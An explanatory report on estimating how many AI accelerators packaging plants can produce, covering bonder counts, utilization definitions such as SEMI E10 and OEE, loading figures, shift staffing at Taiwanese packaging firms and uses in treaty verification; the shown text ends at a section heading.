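# How hard packaging lines run and how fast they ramp up: utilization, shifts and start-up time in estimates of AI chip output

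## Why does output depend on more than the number of packaging tools?

A capacity-based estimate calculates a factory's output by multiplying the number of tools by how fast they work, how many hours they run and what share of the product is good. For AI chips, an inspector might count the packaging tools. But two plants with identical machines can ship very different amounts, depending on their shifts, stoppages and orders, and on how recently the machines arrived. An outsider sees little of this.

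### What the tools make

An AI accelerator is a processor that does the heavy arithmetic of training and running AI models. It is a package of several pieces of silicon, or dies, though people call it a chip. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, logic dies do the computing, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them supply them with data, and an interposer underneath connects the two. The interposer is usually a slice of silicon with dense copper wiring. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator joins two large logic dies with eight HBM stacks. Advanced packaging means joining processor and memory this closely, and the leading version is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

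Building each HBM stack is itself a packaging job. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, describe stacks of eight or twelve thinned DRAM (ordinary computer memory) dies on top of a base die, with vertical connections carrying power and signals through the layers. If each memory die takes one bond, an accelerator with eight stacks needs 64 or 96 bonds for its memory alone.

A bonder is the machine that places and joins the dies. In ordinary flip-chip assembly, a fast placement tool sets the dies down, and an oven then melts the solder under many of them at once. Patel (2022) explains in *Advanced Packaging Part 3* that this heats the whole package, whose materials expand at different rates, so the package can warp and some joints form badly. A thermocompression bonder instead takes one die at a time, presses it into place and heats it from above until the solder melts.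 This makes more even joints and works with much thinner dies, which is why HBM makers adopted it, but it is slow. In early 2022, Patel put an advanced thermocompression bonder at 500 to 1,000 dies an hour and a cost of about $1.25 million, compared with 3,000 to 10,000 dies an hour and about $450,000 for a flip-chip placement tool.

Memory makers differ in how much of the joining they do in the bonder. Samsung and Micron complete the joints layer by layer, through a film that fills the gaps. SK hynix melts the joints of the whole stack in one batch, which Patel and colleagues call far more productive. However, ASMPT, a bonder maker, points out that heating the full stack makes warpage and the gaps between dies harder to control. SK hynix also still depends on its bonders. In April 2025, the Korean supplier Hanmi pulled its service engineers out of SK hynix's plants in a dispute over orders.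 Patel and colleagues judged that without them, shipments of SK hynix's main products would have stopped within months, if not weeks.

### Why an inspector might count bonders

Several proposed international agreements on AI depend on knowing where the chips are. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have the parties track new AI chips as factories produce them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think production monitoring is feasible because so few companies are involved: TSMC dominates advanced packaging, and three firms make HBM. (Chinese memory makers have begun to add a small supply.) They suggest tracking chip-making equipment too, since covert factories become more practical as a violation requires less computing.

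Bonders look like good candidates for such tracking. Yole Group's *Advanced packaging is the engine driving back‑end equipment growth* names only a handful of makers and puts world sales of thermocompression bonders at about $542 million in 2025. At Patel's 2022 price, that would be a little over 400 machines, or fewer if prices have risen since. Some single orders are large enough for the trade press to cover. For example, TrendForce (2025) relayed a report that Micron had ordered around 50 bonders from Hanmi.

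A state can declare its chip-making machines accurately and still under-report what they produce. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists this first among the ways a state might make AI chips in secret. An inspector with the list of machines would then have to work out what they could have made.

### The estimating formula

The calculation is a single multiplication:

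good units = tools × rated throughput × calendar hours × productive share × yield × ramp factor

- Tools are the bonders installed on the line.
- Rated throughput is the number of units per hour that one tool handles when running as specified. For a bonder, a unit is one bonded die.
- Calendar hours are all the hours in the period, day and night: 8,760 in an ordinary year.
- Productive share is the fraction of those hours in which the tool processes product. Unstaffed nights, repairs and waits for material all reduce it.
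- Yield is the fraction of processed units that work.
- Ramp factor is the line's average output over the period as a fraction of its full planned output. It is 1 for a mature line. For a line that climbs steadily from nothing to full output over the whole period, it is 0.5.

New lines tend to have more stoppages and more defective product. To avoid counting these losses twice, productive share and yield should describe the line after start-up, and the ramp factor should cover the start-up itself.

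Factories use nearly the same multiplication when they decide which machines to buy. *Cost of Ownership for c-Si Wet Processes* (2012), by the consultancy Wright Williams & Kelly, divides a machine's lifetime cost by the number of good units it will make, calculated as life × throughput × yield × utilization. The metrics follow guide E35 from the industry body SEMI, which applies to any equipment that processes semiconductor units. The paper gives the example of a machine that handles 1,200 wafers an hour. The machine loses 5.51 of the 168 hours in a week to maintenance and repair, leaving 162.49. Multiplying those hours by the throughput and by a yield of 99.96% gives about 194,900 good wafers a week.

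The productive share in that example is almost 97%, but this figure isn't a reliable guide for bonders. The machine cleans and textures wafers for solar cells, and the model assumes it is never idle, whether from gaps between batches or unstaffed shifts. The result is therefore what the machine could make if work never ran short.

The terms are multiplied together, so an error in any one of them changes the estimate by the same proportion, and errors in the same direction compound. An inspector who has the right tool count but sets productive share, yield and ramp factor each 10% too low will estimate 73% of the true output. The excess factor, actual output divided by estimated output, is then 1.37.

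Some of the terms have little to do with how hard a plant runs. Patel's range for throughput spans a factor of two. A twelve-layer stack needs 50% more bonds than an eight-layer one, and it fails more often because one bad layer can spoil the stack. By the simple rule that Patel and colleagues give, a 99% success rate at each bond leaves 92% of eight-layer stacks good and 89% of twelve-layer ones (they print 87% for the second, which looks like a slip). Counting productive tool-hours (tools × calendar hours × productive share) before multiplying by the remaining terms helps keep running time separate from these factors.

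### A line of 100 bonders

A line of 100 bonders, about twice Micron's reported order, would have 100 × 8,760 = 876,000 tool-hours a year. If the bonders process product 60% of the time, the line delivers 525,600 productive tool-hours. At 90%, the same machines deliver 788,400. Both percentages are illustrative.

If an inspector assumes 60% utilization and the true figure is 90%, the gap is 262,800 productive tool-hours, an excess factor of 1.5. Another 50 bonders running at 60% would add the same number of hours. An operator who wanted that extra output could buy 50 machines and hide them, or run the declared machines harder, which would leave no undeclared machines to find.

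Start-up time widens the range. If the same 100 bonders spent the year climbing steadily to full output, with a settled productive share of 60%, they would do the equivalent of 262,800 productive tool-hours on a mature line. That is a third of what they could do in a later year at 90%. The date of the count also matters, because capacity can grow during the year. Epoch AI puts TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later, and assumes linear growth between the two. Applying the midpoint of the later range to all of 2025 would overstate the year's capacity by about 30%.

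### The slowest step sets the pace

Bonding is one of several steps. A plant also has to thin the wafers, cut them into dies, mould a protective casing around the finished stack, inspect it and test it. Suppose the bonders on a line can turn out 1,000 stacks a day but the testers can handle only 700. The line then ships 700 a day, and the bonders are idle much of the time unless the operator lets untested stacks pile up. Buying more testers can raise shipments by 43% without adding bonders.

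The slowest step is the bottleneck, and its utilization limits output. Planners inside chip plants treat it this way. The model in *Capacity Planning for Cluster Tools in the Semiconductor Industry* (2016), for example, spreads work across machines to keep the utilization of the busiest one as low as possible. The bottleneck can also move, so a bonder's utilization in one month may be a poor guide to the next, even if the bonder itself hasn't changed. *Dynamic Multi-Criteria Bottleneck Severity Index (DMBSI) for Semiconductor Wafer Manufacturing* (2026) proposes a way to track the bottleneck over time, using the time-stamped logs that factories already keep.

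Bottlenecks also move between industries. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging held back accelerator production in late 2024 and early 2025, and then memory did. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest US chip designers bought 98% to 99% of CoWoS supply around the turn of 2025 and 83% to 86% in the later quarters of that year, after TSMC had expanded. Because these shares cover only four customers' purchases, they give a rough idea of slack but do not measure how busy the machines were.

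An inspector can use the number of bonders to calculate the most bonded stacks a line could ship. Actual output will be lower, perhaps much lower, if something else is scarcer. This may be the case in China in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million accelerators this year, with HBM as the main constraint. It derives the domestic HBM supply from the number of memory wafers that Chinese firms start. If those wafers are the limit, multiplying the number of bonders by their capacity would overestimate output.

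A ceiling based on the number of HBM bonders in China also covers only accelerators that use Chinese-made HBM, however accurate the count. In Epoch AI's breakdown, about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million accelerators do. Another 750,000 use a slower, non-HBM memory, and most of the rest use foreign HBM stacks that Chinese firms had stockpiled or smuggled in.

### What is normal and what is possible

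The same formula can estimate how much a plant with these machines usually makes or how much it could make if the operator tried, but the two estimates need different numbers.

Someone forecasting a rival's chip supply wants to know the likely output, which Epoch AI estimates for Huawei as a median with a range. Such a forecast should use the productive share that plants of that type normally achieve, after allowing for idle shifts and weak orders. It should also exclude tools used for other products, of which there can be many. Patel reports that Intel owned nearly 300 thermocompression bonders in early 2022 and used many of them on ordinary packages that did not strictly need them.

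A treaty inspector more often wants an upper bound. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says factory inspections could be used to check that a plant makes no more than an agreed number of chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would have inspectors check that plants have the capacity they claim. An upper bound has to use the highest productive share that the machines and staff could sustain. It also has to include bonders now used for other products, because the operator could switch them to AI chips.

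Confusing the normal share with the ceiling can lead an inspector to miss hidden output or to suspect an honest plant. Suppose a state declares 100 bonders and an output that implies 525,600 productive tool-hours. An inspector who applies a normal share of 60% finds an exact match and may look no further. But with a ceiling of 90%, the same bonders could have worked up to 262,800 more productive tool-hours. This gap is not evidence of cheating, but the declaration alone cannot rule cheating out. An inspector who took 90% as the normal share would make the opposite mistake and count slow night shifts at an honest plant as missing chips. The ceiling is most useful when a plant appears to exceed it. If the plant's purchases of materials implied 850,000 productive tool-hours, above the ceiling of 788,400, and the throughput and yield figures were sound, some bonders would have to be missing from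 the list.

Most public data on running time come from commercial firms, so they mainly reflect normal commercial use. These firms leave machines idle when they have few orders or when a night shift would cost more than it earns. A government that wanted chips badly enough could run the machines anyway, though it would still have to stop its bonders for cleaning and repair.

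## What does a utilization figure measure?

The productive share in the estimating formula is a fraction of all calendar hours. Published figures for "availability" or "utilization" usually leave out some of those hours, and many don't measure hours at all. An estimator therefore has to know the denominator of each figure before using it.

### The six states of a machine

Chip plants have had a common way to log machine time since 1986, when SEMI published the first version of its E10 standard. E10 defines six basic states, and a machine is always in exactly one of them, so the hours in all six add up to total calendar time. Pomorski's *Major Revision Update for SEMI E10 Specification* says that plants use these hours to analyse their capacity, and that buyers and suppliers of machines use the same terms when they negotiate over performance. The OPC Foundation, which sets standards for exchanging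 industrial data, has adopted the six states so that machine-vision systems can report their condition.

The table below follows definitions from a newsletter by FabTime (2009), which makes software for chip plants. Its references to installation and holidays come from Robinson's *What Do We Mean When We Refer to Tool Availability?*, written for INFICON, an equipment and software supplier. The last column shows how an imaginary bonder spends a four-week month (672 hours). The 48 non-scheduled hours match one of Robinson's examples, and the other hours are illustrative.

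| State | What falls in it | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Productive | Processing product, including rework | 420 |
| Standby | Fit to work, but without material, an operator, supporting equipment or an instruction | 72 |
| Engineering | Fit to work, but in use for experiments, such as trials of a new process or new software | 60 |
| Scheduled downtime | Planned maintenance, changes of consumable parts, setup | 44 |
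| Unscheduled downtime | Repairs, waits for repairs, checks after repairs | 28 |
| Non-scheduled | Unstaffed shifts, holidays, factory shutdowns, installation and moves | 48 |

Some of these boundaries depend on how a plant organises its work. If a bonder sits idle all night, the hours count as standby when the plant has a night shift but no material reaches the bonder, and as non-scheduled when the plant has no night shift. The lost output is the same either way, but the hours enter the percentages below differently.

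Non-scheduled time also covers machines in good working order. In slow periods, Robinson writes, some plants put a tool into "soft idle", where it needs only qualification runs before it can return to production. For an inspector, such a tool is spare capacity. A plant might bring it back for a few days while another tool undergoes long maintenance, then idle it again. Other plants idle tools because they are short of staff, or to save energy and materials.

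The label "non-scheduled" can also cover broken equipment. If one chamber of a multi-chamber tool fails and the production team won't release the whole tool for repair, some plants mark the chamber non-scheduled so the loss doesn't count against the maintenance team. Other plants record the chamber as down at production's request.

The distinction between scheduled and unscheduled downtime is also loose. *Developing Overall Equipment Effectiveness Metrics for Prototype Precision Manufacturing* (O'Neill, 2011) describes work on machine tracking at a maker of hard-drive components, where staff disagreed about which stoppages counted as scheduled. SEMI's guidance didn't settle this, because it listed changes of consumables, maintenance delays and facility problems under both categories. The company also recorded only stoppages longer than 90 seconds, so a machine that kept jamming for a minute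 at a time could appear to run without a break.

### One bonder, four availabilities

SEMI defines availability as the probability that a machine will be in a condition to do its job when required. In practice, plants calculate it by dividing the hours when the machine was fit to work by some total. Robinson found that INFICON's customers disagreed about both numbers.

The first disagreement concerns engineering time. If engineers borrow a working bonder for an experiment, the maintenance team has done its job, but the production team can't use the machine. Robinson says the time belongs under downtime if production couldn't have used the machine anyway. The second disagreement concerns non-scheduled time. When managers switch a tool off for a month because orders are weak, including that month in the total makes the maintenance team look bad for a business decision, but leaving it out hides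 the idle time from anyone judging how well the factory uses its equipment.

Utilization has four possible definitions, because there are two choices of hours for the numerator and two for the denominator. The results for the bonder in the table are as follows.

| INFICON's name | Hours above the line | Hours below the line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational availability | Productive + standby + engineering = 552 | All except non-scheduled = 624 | 88% |
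| E79 availability | Productive + standby + engineering = 552 | All hours = 672 | 82% |
| Operational manufacturing | Productive + standby = 492 | All except non-scheduled = 624 | 79% |
| E79 manufacturing | Productive + standby = 492 | All hours = 672 | 73% |

Robinson expects maintenance teams to prefer the first. Finance departments typically want all hours in the denominator. Every figure in this example is reported correctly, yet the highest is 15 percentage points above the lowest.

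The gap can be much wider if a plant uses soft idle heavily. Suppose a bonder spends two of the four weeks in soft idle and is fit to work for 300 of the other 336 hours. Its operational availability is 89%, about the same as before, but its E79 availability is 45%.

All four figures count standby as available time, so they measure how long the bonder could have worked. Its productive share, the time it actually spent processing product, was 420 of 672 hours, or 62.5%.

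"Utilization" also has several definitions. SEMI's E10 has two: total utilization divides productive time by all hours, and operational utilization leaves out non-scheduled time. For this bonder they are 62.5% and 67%. FabTime instead divides productive time by productive plus standby time, because this ratio governs how long material waits in a queue. By that definition, the bonder's utilization is 85%. The company in O'Neill's thesis divides running time by calendar time less scheduled downtime, which can include engineering tests. That gives 74%, or 81% if non-scheduled hours are also subtracted.

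Only SEMI's total utilization is the same as productive share. An estimator who read that the bonder had 85% utilization and put that figure into the formula would overestimate its output by 37%.

### Overall equipment efficiency

A machine can be busy for many hours and still produce little, if it runs slowly or spoils its work. A second SEMI standard, E79, deals with this. In it, SEMI defines overall equipment efficiency (OEE), which compares the good units a machine made with the number it could have made by running perfectly for every hour of the period. FabTime (2011) gives it as a product of three factors:

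OEE = availability efficiency × performance efficiency × quality efficiency

Suppose the bonder could in theory place 1,000 dies an hour but averages 900 while it is productive, and 98% of its bonds are good.

- Availability efficiency is uptime divided by all hours. Both kinds of downtime reduce it, and so does non-scheduled time. For the bonder it is 552 ÷ 672, or 82.1%.
- Performance efficiency is the time that the units would have taken at theoretical speed, divided by uptime. It has two parts. Operational efficiency is productive time divided by uptime, so standby and engineering reduce it; here it is 420 ÷ 552, or 76.1%. Rate efficiency compares actual with theoretical speed and is 90%. Multiplying the two gives 68.5%.
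- Quality efficiency is the good share of the units processed. Scrap and rework reduce it. Here it is 98%.

The bonder's OEE is therefore 55.1%. FabTime also expresses the losses as shares of total time. Of the 672 hours, the bonder lost 120 to downtime and non-scheduled time, and 132 to standby and engineering. It lost the equivalent of another 42 hours to slow running and about 8 to bad bonds, which left the equivalent of 370 hours of good production at full speed.

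The productive share is availability efficiency multiplied by operational efficiency, or 82.1% × 76.1% = 62.5%. OEE also includes speed and quality losses, which the estimating formula already accounts for through throughput and yield. Using the OEE of 55.1% as the productive share, along with the actual speed of 900 dies an hour and the yield of 98%, would count slow running and bad bonds twice and make the estimate 12% too low.

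Theoretical speed is also partly a matter of choice, so two plants with identical machines and output can report different OEEs. O'Neill lists three options: the manufacturer's rating, the fastest time on record in production, and a calculated ideal. The hard-drive company typically used a rule of thumb, such as 1.86 seconds a unit, or about 1,900 units an hour.

OEE has limited meaning even when everyone agrees on the speed. A tool with 10% scheduled downtime can't exceed 90%, and FabTime considers 90% feasible only if the factory runs very steadily and always has material waiting at the tool. OEE is also generally useful only for the bottleneck, since bonders that wait for slower testers have a low OEE however well they work.

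### Why loading can pass 100%

Companies rarely publish figures for individual tools. The "capacity utilization" they report to investors is usually loading, which compares output with the company's own stated capacity. Hua Hong Semiconductor's *Reports 2025 Fourth Quarter Results* (2026) defines it as average monthly wafer output divided by "total estimated monthly capacity", so the calculation doesn't include hours. Hua Hong is a Chinese foundry, which makes wafers and doesn't package chips, but the arithmetic is the same for packaging.

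By this measure, Hua Hong ran at 106.1% in 2025 and at 109.5% in the third quarter of that year. No machine can work more than 168 hours in a week, so figures above 100% are possible only if stated capacity is below the physical maximum. Hua Hong doesn't itemise what its capacity estimate leaves out. A planner would normally start from the machines' rated throughput, allow for maintenance, expected faults and staffing, and assume a product mix. The result is the plant's expected output when it is full.

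A packaging plant might start with the 168 hours in a week for each bonder, then deduct 22 hours for planned maintenance and setup and 20 for repairs and short waits. That leaves 126 productive hours, or 75% of the week. At an average of 800 bonds an hour, the stated capacity would be 100,800 bonds per bonder per week.

If orders surge, the plant might put off six hours of maintenance and use extra technicians to cut the time lost to faults and waits by four hours. The bonder would then work 136 hours and make 108,800 bonds. Its loading would be 108%, but its productive share would be 81%. Even if this plant matched Hua Hong's 109.5%, its bonders would work about 138 hours a week and make no product for the other 30.

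Loading can also rise without extra working time if the product mix differs from the one assumed. Suppose a line can make 12,000 bonds a day, and the plant states its capacity as 1,000 twelve-layer memory stacks. If a fifth of the stacks ordered have only eight layers, the average stack needs 11.2 bonds. The same bonders, working the same hours at the same speed, can then finish 1,071 stacks a day, a loading of 107% when measured in stacks.

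Utilization also depends on which capacity figure is the denominator. Hua Hong's published capacity is a rate at the end of the quarter, for a 30-day month. In the third quarter of 2025 it was 468,000 wafers a month. Shipments averaged about 467,000 a month, nearly 100% of that figure, yet the reported loading was 109.5%. Part of the difference could come from growth in capacity during the quarter, which would make average capacity lower than the closing figure, and part from wafers finished but not yet shipped.

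The reported percentage for that quarter also changed later. Hua Hong Grace Semiconductor's *二零二六年第三季度業績公佈* (2026), published after the company had changed its name and bought another foundry, Huali Micro, gives a loading of 108.7% for the third quarter of 2025 and 102.9% for the third quarter of 2026. The 2025 figure changed only because the company restated its earlier results to include Huali Micro's plants.

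A company-wide figure can also hide large differences between lines. According to StatementDog's *艾克爾 (AMKR) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a summary and transcript of an earnings call, the packaging firm Amkor had overall utilization in the low 70 percent range in the first quarter of 2026, with its advanced lines fuller and its mainstream lines emptier. An estimate for AI accelerators would need the figure for the advanced lines.

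A high loading doesn't by itself show that machines are under strain. *Legacy Chip Overcapacity in China*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions chip plants that reached 99% utilization during the pandemic shortages, and takes this to mean that they ran their tools "too hard, too fast, and for too long". Some of them may have done so. But at the packaging plant above, a loading of 99% would mean 125 productive hours a week, one hour less than the plant had planned for, with all the usual maintenance still done.

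### Two errors and their size

The simplest mistake is to treat loading as productive share. Suppose the packaging plant has 100 bonders and reports 90% loading. If its stated capacity corresponds to 75% of calendar time and the product mix is as planned, the true productive share is 90% × 75% = 67.5%, or 591,300 productive tool-hours a year. An estimator who puts 90% into the formula gets 788,400, which is a third too many.

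The size of this error depends only on how much of the calendar the plant had planned to use. If stated capacity assumes 75% of all hours, the estimate will be a third too high whether the loading is 50% or 100%. An inspector who made this mistake would find a quarter of the expected output missing even if the plant's operator had been honest.

Deducting downtime twice instead makes the estimate too low. Here the estimator starts with the plant's stated capacity, correctly applies the 90% loading, and then takes off another 15% for maintenance, which the stated capacity already allowed for. The estimate falls to about 502,600 productive tool-hours, and the excess factor is 1.18. The missing hours equal the work of 15 more bonders, so the plant could divert that much output and still appear to match the estimate.

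The same error can arise with tool-level data. The bonder in the first table has a productive share of 62.5%, which already excludes its downtime. An estimator who multiplies this by the bonder's 82% availability gets 51%, and the excess factor is 1.22.

The two mistakes can also partly cancel. Using 90% as the productive share and then deducting 15% for maintenance gives 76.5%, which is only 13% above the true 67.5%. Such an estimate could seem accurate when checked against one plant's known output but be wrong for another plant with different planning assumptions.

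To avoid both errors, an analyst must know how many hours the stated capacity is based on, and companies seldom publish that number. If a plant's capacity could be based on anywhere from 60% to 80% of calendar hours, a loading of 90% could mean that the plant is productive for between 54% and 72% of them.

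## How many hours a week do packaging lines run?

Unstaffed shifts can be the main reason a plant's stated capacity differs from what it could produce running around the clock. A bonder that runs one shift on weekdays is idle for three-quarters of the week even if it never breaks down. Large packaging plants seem to lose very little time this way. Recruitment material from Taiwan describes crews covering all 168 hours of the week, and ASE, the world's largest packaging and testing contractor, paid staff extra to keep working over Lunar New Year 2026.

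### The arithmetic of shifts

| Pattern | Hours a week | Share of the week | Continuous hours ÷ these hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 8-hour shift, five days | 40 | 24% | 4.2 |
| Two 8-hour shifts, five days | 80 | 48% | 2.1 |
| Three 8-hour shifts, five days | 120 | 71% | 1.4 |
| Three 8-hour shifts, six days | 144 | 86% | 1.17 |
| Two 12-hour shifts, seven days | 168 | 100% | 1 |

The last column gives the factor by which a line's weekly hours exceed the estimate if the estimator assumes that row's shift pattern but the line runs continuously. For example, 100 bonders have 12,000 staffed tool-hours a week on three weekday shifts and 16,800 when running continuously.

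These are staffed hours, which include time lost to repairs, maintenance and waiting. The ratios hold only if the machines lose the same proportion of staffed time under both patterns, and they may not. A plant that closes at weekends can have technicians do maintenance on Saturday, while a continuous plant has to stop machines that would otherwise be working. If each bonder needs 10 hours of planned maintenance a week, it is available for 158 hours at the continuous plant and 120 at the other, and the factor falls from 1.4 to about 1.3.

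Running a line continuously normally takes four crews, because a week has 168 hours, or 42 per crew. The crews can rotate through three eight-hour shifts or work 12-hour shifts with alternating days off. The machines are staffed for the same hours either way.

### Crews at ASE and SPIL

ASE uses 12-hour shifts at its plant in Chungli, Taiwan. Its recruitment slides, *日月光中壢廠菁英人才計畫* (2023), list two options for production operators, fixed days (07:00 to 19:05) or fixed nights (19:00 to 07:05). Operators work two days and then have two off, so each shift needs two crews. The five-minute overlap leaves time for a handover, which the slides list among the operators' duties.

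Each shift includes two hours of breaks. The line would lose 28 hours a week if every machine stopped during its operator's breaks, but crews can stagger their breaks, and an automated machine loaded with material can run unattended for a while.

Siliconware Precision (SPIL), another packaging firm in the ASE group, recruited for the same shift pattern at a new plant in Erlin. The terms appear in a county government notice, 彰化縣政府's *彰化縣中科二林園區矽品精密徵才資訊 Q&A* (2021). Machine operators would work fixed 12-hour day or night shifts, two on and two off. Equipment engineers would work the same hours but rotate between days and nights, while process engineers would mostly work from 08:30 to 17:30. Equipment engineers would therefore be there to repair a jammed bonder overnight, but a harder process problem might have to wait until morning.

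The number of jobs on each shift is better evidence than the timetable, since a plant could keep a skeleton crew at night. In the next year's edition, 彰化縣政府 (2022) listed 200 openings for technical assistants on the day shift and 200 on the night shift, out of 750 jobs in the first phase. SPIL evidently planned to run about as much of the plant at night as during the day.

Maintenance trainees at ASE's Kaohsiung site also seem to work long shifts. National Kaohsiung University of Science and Technology's *實習機構基本資料與評估表* (2022), an assessment of ASE as an internship host, lists a 10-hour day, a 40-hour week and a shift-work allowance for equipment assistants. A 12-hour shift with two hours of breaks would leave 10 hours of work.

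SPIL also preferred applicants who could work overtime in peak season, with three days on and one off. This schedule raises each worker's shifts by half, but it can't add hours to a machine that already has an operator day and night. With more people on each shift, the plant can run more machines at once or have fewer sitting idle until a worker is free.

These documents come from one corporate group in Taiwan and describe planned staffing, not whether the machines had work. For Amkor, TSMC's packaging plants, the Korean HBM makers and mainland Chinese firms, the argument that lines run continuously is mainly about cost.

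A firm can get the same staffed hours from 100 bonders running continuously or from 140 running three shifts a day on weekdays only. At Patel's 2022 price of about $1.25 million each, the extra 40 bonders would cost $50 million, or $10 million a year if they last five years. Running the 100 bonders at weekends instead adds about 250,000 machine-hours a year. At SPIL's 2022 pay of roughly NT$30,700 to NT$35,700 a month, basic wages for those hours would be less than $2 million a year, even with one operator for every bonder. Night and holiday premiums, technicians and higher Korean wages would all add to the labor cost, but probably not enough to bring it to $10 million a year. A firm with enough orders therefore has a strong reason to staff weekends before it buys more machines.

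### Why official averages are too low

The U.S. Census Bureau collects data on how many days and hours a week plants operate and how many weeks they operate in the quarter, according to its *About the Quarterly Survey of Plant Capacity Utilization (QPC)*. It publishes the results for 93 industry groups, most of which follow four-digit industry codes. The code that includes semiconductors also includes circuit boards, connectors and other components, so its average doesn't isolate chip plants, let alone packaging lines.

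A bigger problem is that the survey averages hours across plants, while an estimator needs the average across machines. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Methodology* explains that large plants are more likely to be sampled, and that the Bureau weights each plant's hours by the inverse of its chance of selection. This is the right way to find the hours of the average plant. But suppose an industry has nine workshops with five bonders each, open 40 hours a week, and one factory with 200 bonders that never closes. The average plant runs 53 hours a week, and the average bonder runs 144.

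The survey is also voluntary, and usually only 40% to 45% of plants respond. Some have made large mistakes. In *Using the Survey of Plant Capacity to Measure Capital Utilization*, Gorodnichenko and Shapiro (2009) had to correct entries of 200 hours a week in data from an earlier version of the survey. The plants had apparently multiplied a 40-hour week by five days.

Gorodnichenko and Shapiro report that, by some measures, the average workweek of capital in US manufacturing was as short as 55 hours. They also found that the best practical way to weight plants by capital is to use the original cost of their buildings and machines. The 55-hour figure covers all of manufacturing, and their data end in 2004. Applying it to a packaging line that runs continuously, 168 hours a week, would understate the line's hours by a factor of three.

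### Hours in a Chinese listing document

Companies that apply to list their shares in Hong Kong often disclose capacity and utilization, and some explain how they calculate them. For example, a packaging firm with plants in Nanjing and Yangzhou describes its method in a draft listing document on the Hong Kong exchange's site, HKEX. The firm calculates design capacity by multiplying the hours it expects to operate in a calendar year by its estimated hourly output, but it doesn't give the number of hours.

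The firm reports 77.4% utilization at Nanjing in the first half of 2025. At the estimated hourly rate, the plant's output was equivalent to 130 hours of operation a week if the firm expected to run it for 168 hours, or 93 if it expected 120. The firm must have chosen a number of hours to calculate its capacity, so an inspector with access to its planners could ask them for it.

### Working through Lunar New Year

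Lunar New Year is a good test of whether a plant runs continuously, because a plant that staffs every ordinary weekend might still close for the main holiday of the year. On the earnings call transcribed in MarketBeat's *ASE Technology Q1 2026 Earnings Report* (2026), ASE's executives said that revenue from packaging and testing reached NT$112.4 billion in the first quarter, 2% more than in the previous quarter, despite fewer working days. The gross margin fell by 0.3 percentage points, which ASE attributed partly to higher pay rates over the holiday and partly to depreciation of equipment it was preparing for expansion.

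The first quarter had 90 days and the previous quarter had 92, so revenue per calendar day rose by about 5%. If ASE had closed every line for a week, it would have had to earn about 14% more on each remaining day than it did per day in the previous quarter. That is possible, since prices, exchange rates and product mix also affect revenue, but the revenue and the holiday wages together suggest that much of the company kept working. ASE doesn't say how many lines ran or whether they were fully staffed.

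ASE paid for holiday shifts when its overall utilization was around 80%. It called that figure slightly misleading, because it was installing new capacity and consolidating older lines, and said loading was "actually a little better". Even so, holiday shifts evidently don't mean that all of a company's capacity is in use.

Holidays have little effect on an annual estimate. Closing for one full week removes 1.9% of the year's hours, and closing for two removes 3.8%. Holidays affect a quarterly estimate more, because one week is almost 8% of the quarter.

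### When part-time running is plausible

Pilot lines are the most likely exception, because they are mainly used to develop a process and the engineers who do this tend to work days. The firm in Nanjing may be an example. It says it became able to mass-produce 2.5D/3D packages, the category that includes CoWoS, in 2025. But it earned only 603,000 yuan from these packages in 2024, about 0.1% of its packaging revenue, and nothing in the first half of 2025. Tools used only for these packages are unlikely to have needed a night shift.

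Weak demand can have the same effect on a mature line. The Nanjing plant's utilization was only 38.1% in 2022. If its stated capacity assumed continuous running, it could have done that work in 64 hours a week, which fits within two weekday shifts. But a firm can also keep its night crews and put some machines into soft idle, as Robinson describes. The plant is then open all week while many of its bonders aren't running, so an inspector could learn little about each tool's hours from lights and car parks at night.

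A shortage of workers has to be fairly severe before it stops the machines, because the remaining workers can do extra days. If one of four crews left and the others kept to 42 hours a week, the line would be staffed for 126 hours a week, or 75% of the time. But if everyone moved from two days on and two off to three on and one off, the plant could cover every shift with a third fewer people. Each would average 63 hours a week at work, including breaks, which would be hard to sustain. SPIL advertised NT$37,000 to NT$45,000 a month for peak season with overtime, only 21% to 26% above its ordinary range. If the two ranges are comparable, most of its workers probably did the extra days for only part of the month.

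Limited electricity could also shorten the week. A plant that had to close for two days in seven would lose 29% of its hours. A plant that chose to close at night would still need power to condition the air in its clean rooms, which limits the savings. ASE tells recruits at Chungli that it keeps the whole plant at constant temperature and humidity.

### What to assume

The best default for a large line that has finished start-up and has orders is 168 staffed hours a week. Someone forecasting normal output could subtract a week or two a year for holidays if there is evidence that the plant closes. An inspector calculating a ceiling shouldn't subtract anything, because ASE's experience suggests that a plant can work through a holiday if it pays for it.

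Evidence from Korea and mainland China is thin, which matters more for forecasts than for ceilings. If a Chinese line runs three shifts on weekdays only, a forecast that assumes 168 hours a week will be up to 40% too high. The ceiling would still be right, because the operator could add weekend crews without buying more bonders. For a pilot line or small workshop, a forecast might reasonably use anything from 40 to 168 hours until someone has seen the rosters, but the ceiling should still use 168.

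If a line already runs continuously, its operator can add almost no hidden output by adding shifts. Ending a two-week annual closure would raise the excess factor only to 1.04. If an estimator had wrongly assumed three weekday shifts, the excess factor for the same line could be 1.4 even though the operator had done nothing unusual. To get much more time from bonders that already have four crews, an operator would have to reduce the hours when staffed machines are under repair or waiting for work.

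## How much time do bonders lose to maintenance, faults and changeovers?

A bonder can't run for all 168 hours of the week, even with a crew day and night. It needs cleaning and calibration, its parts wear out, dies jam in it, and technicians have to set it up again for each new product. No public study appears to measure how much time HBM bonders lose this way. The closest substitutes are makers' specifications and studies of die-attach machines, which glue dies into ordinary chip packages. They suggest that a well-run bonder making one product loses between 5% and 15% of its time to unavoidable stoppages.

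### What stops a bonder

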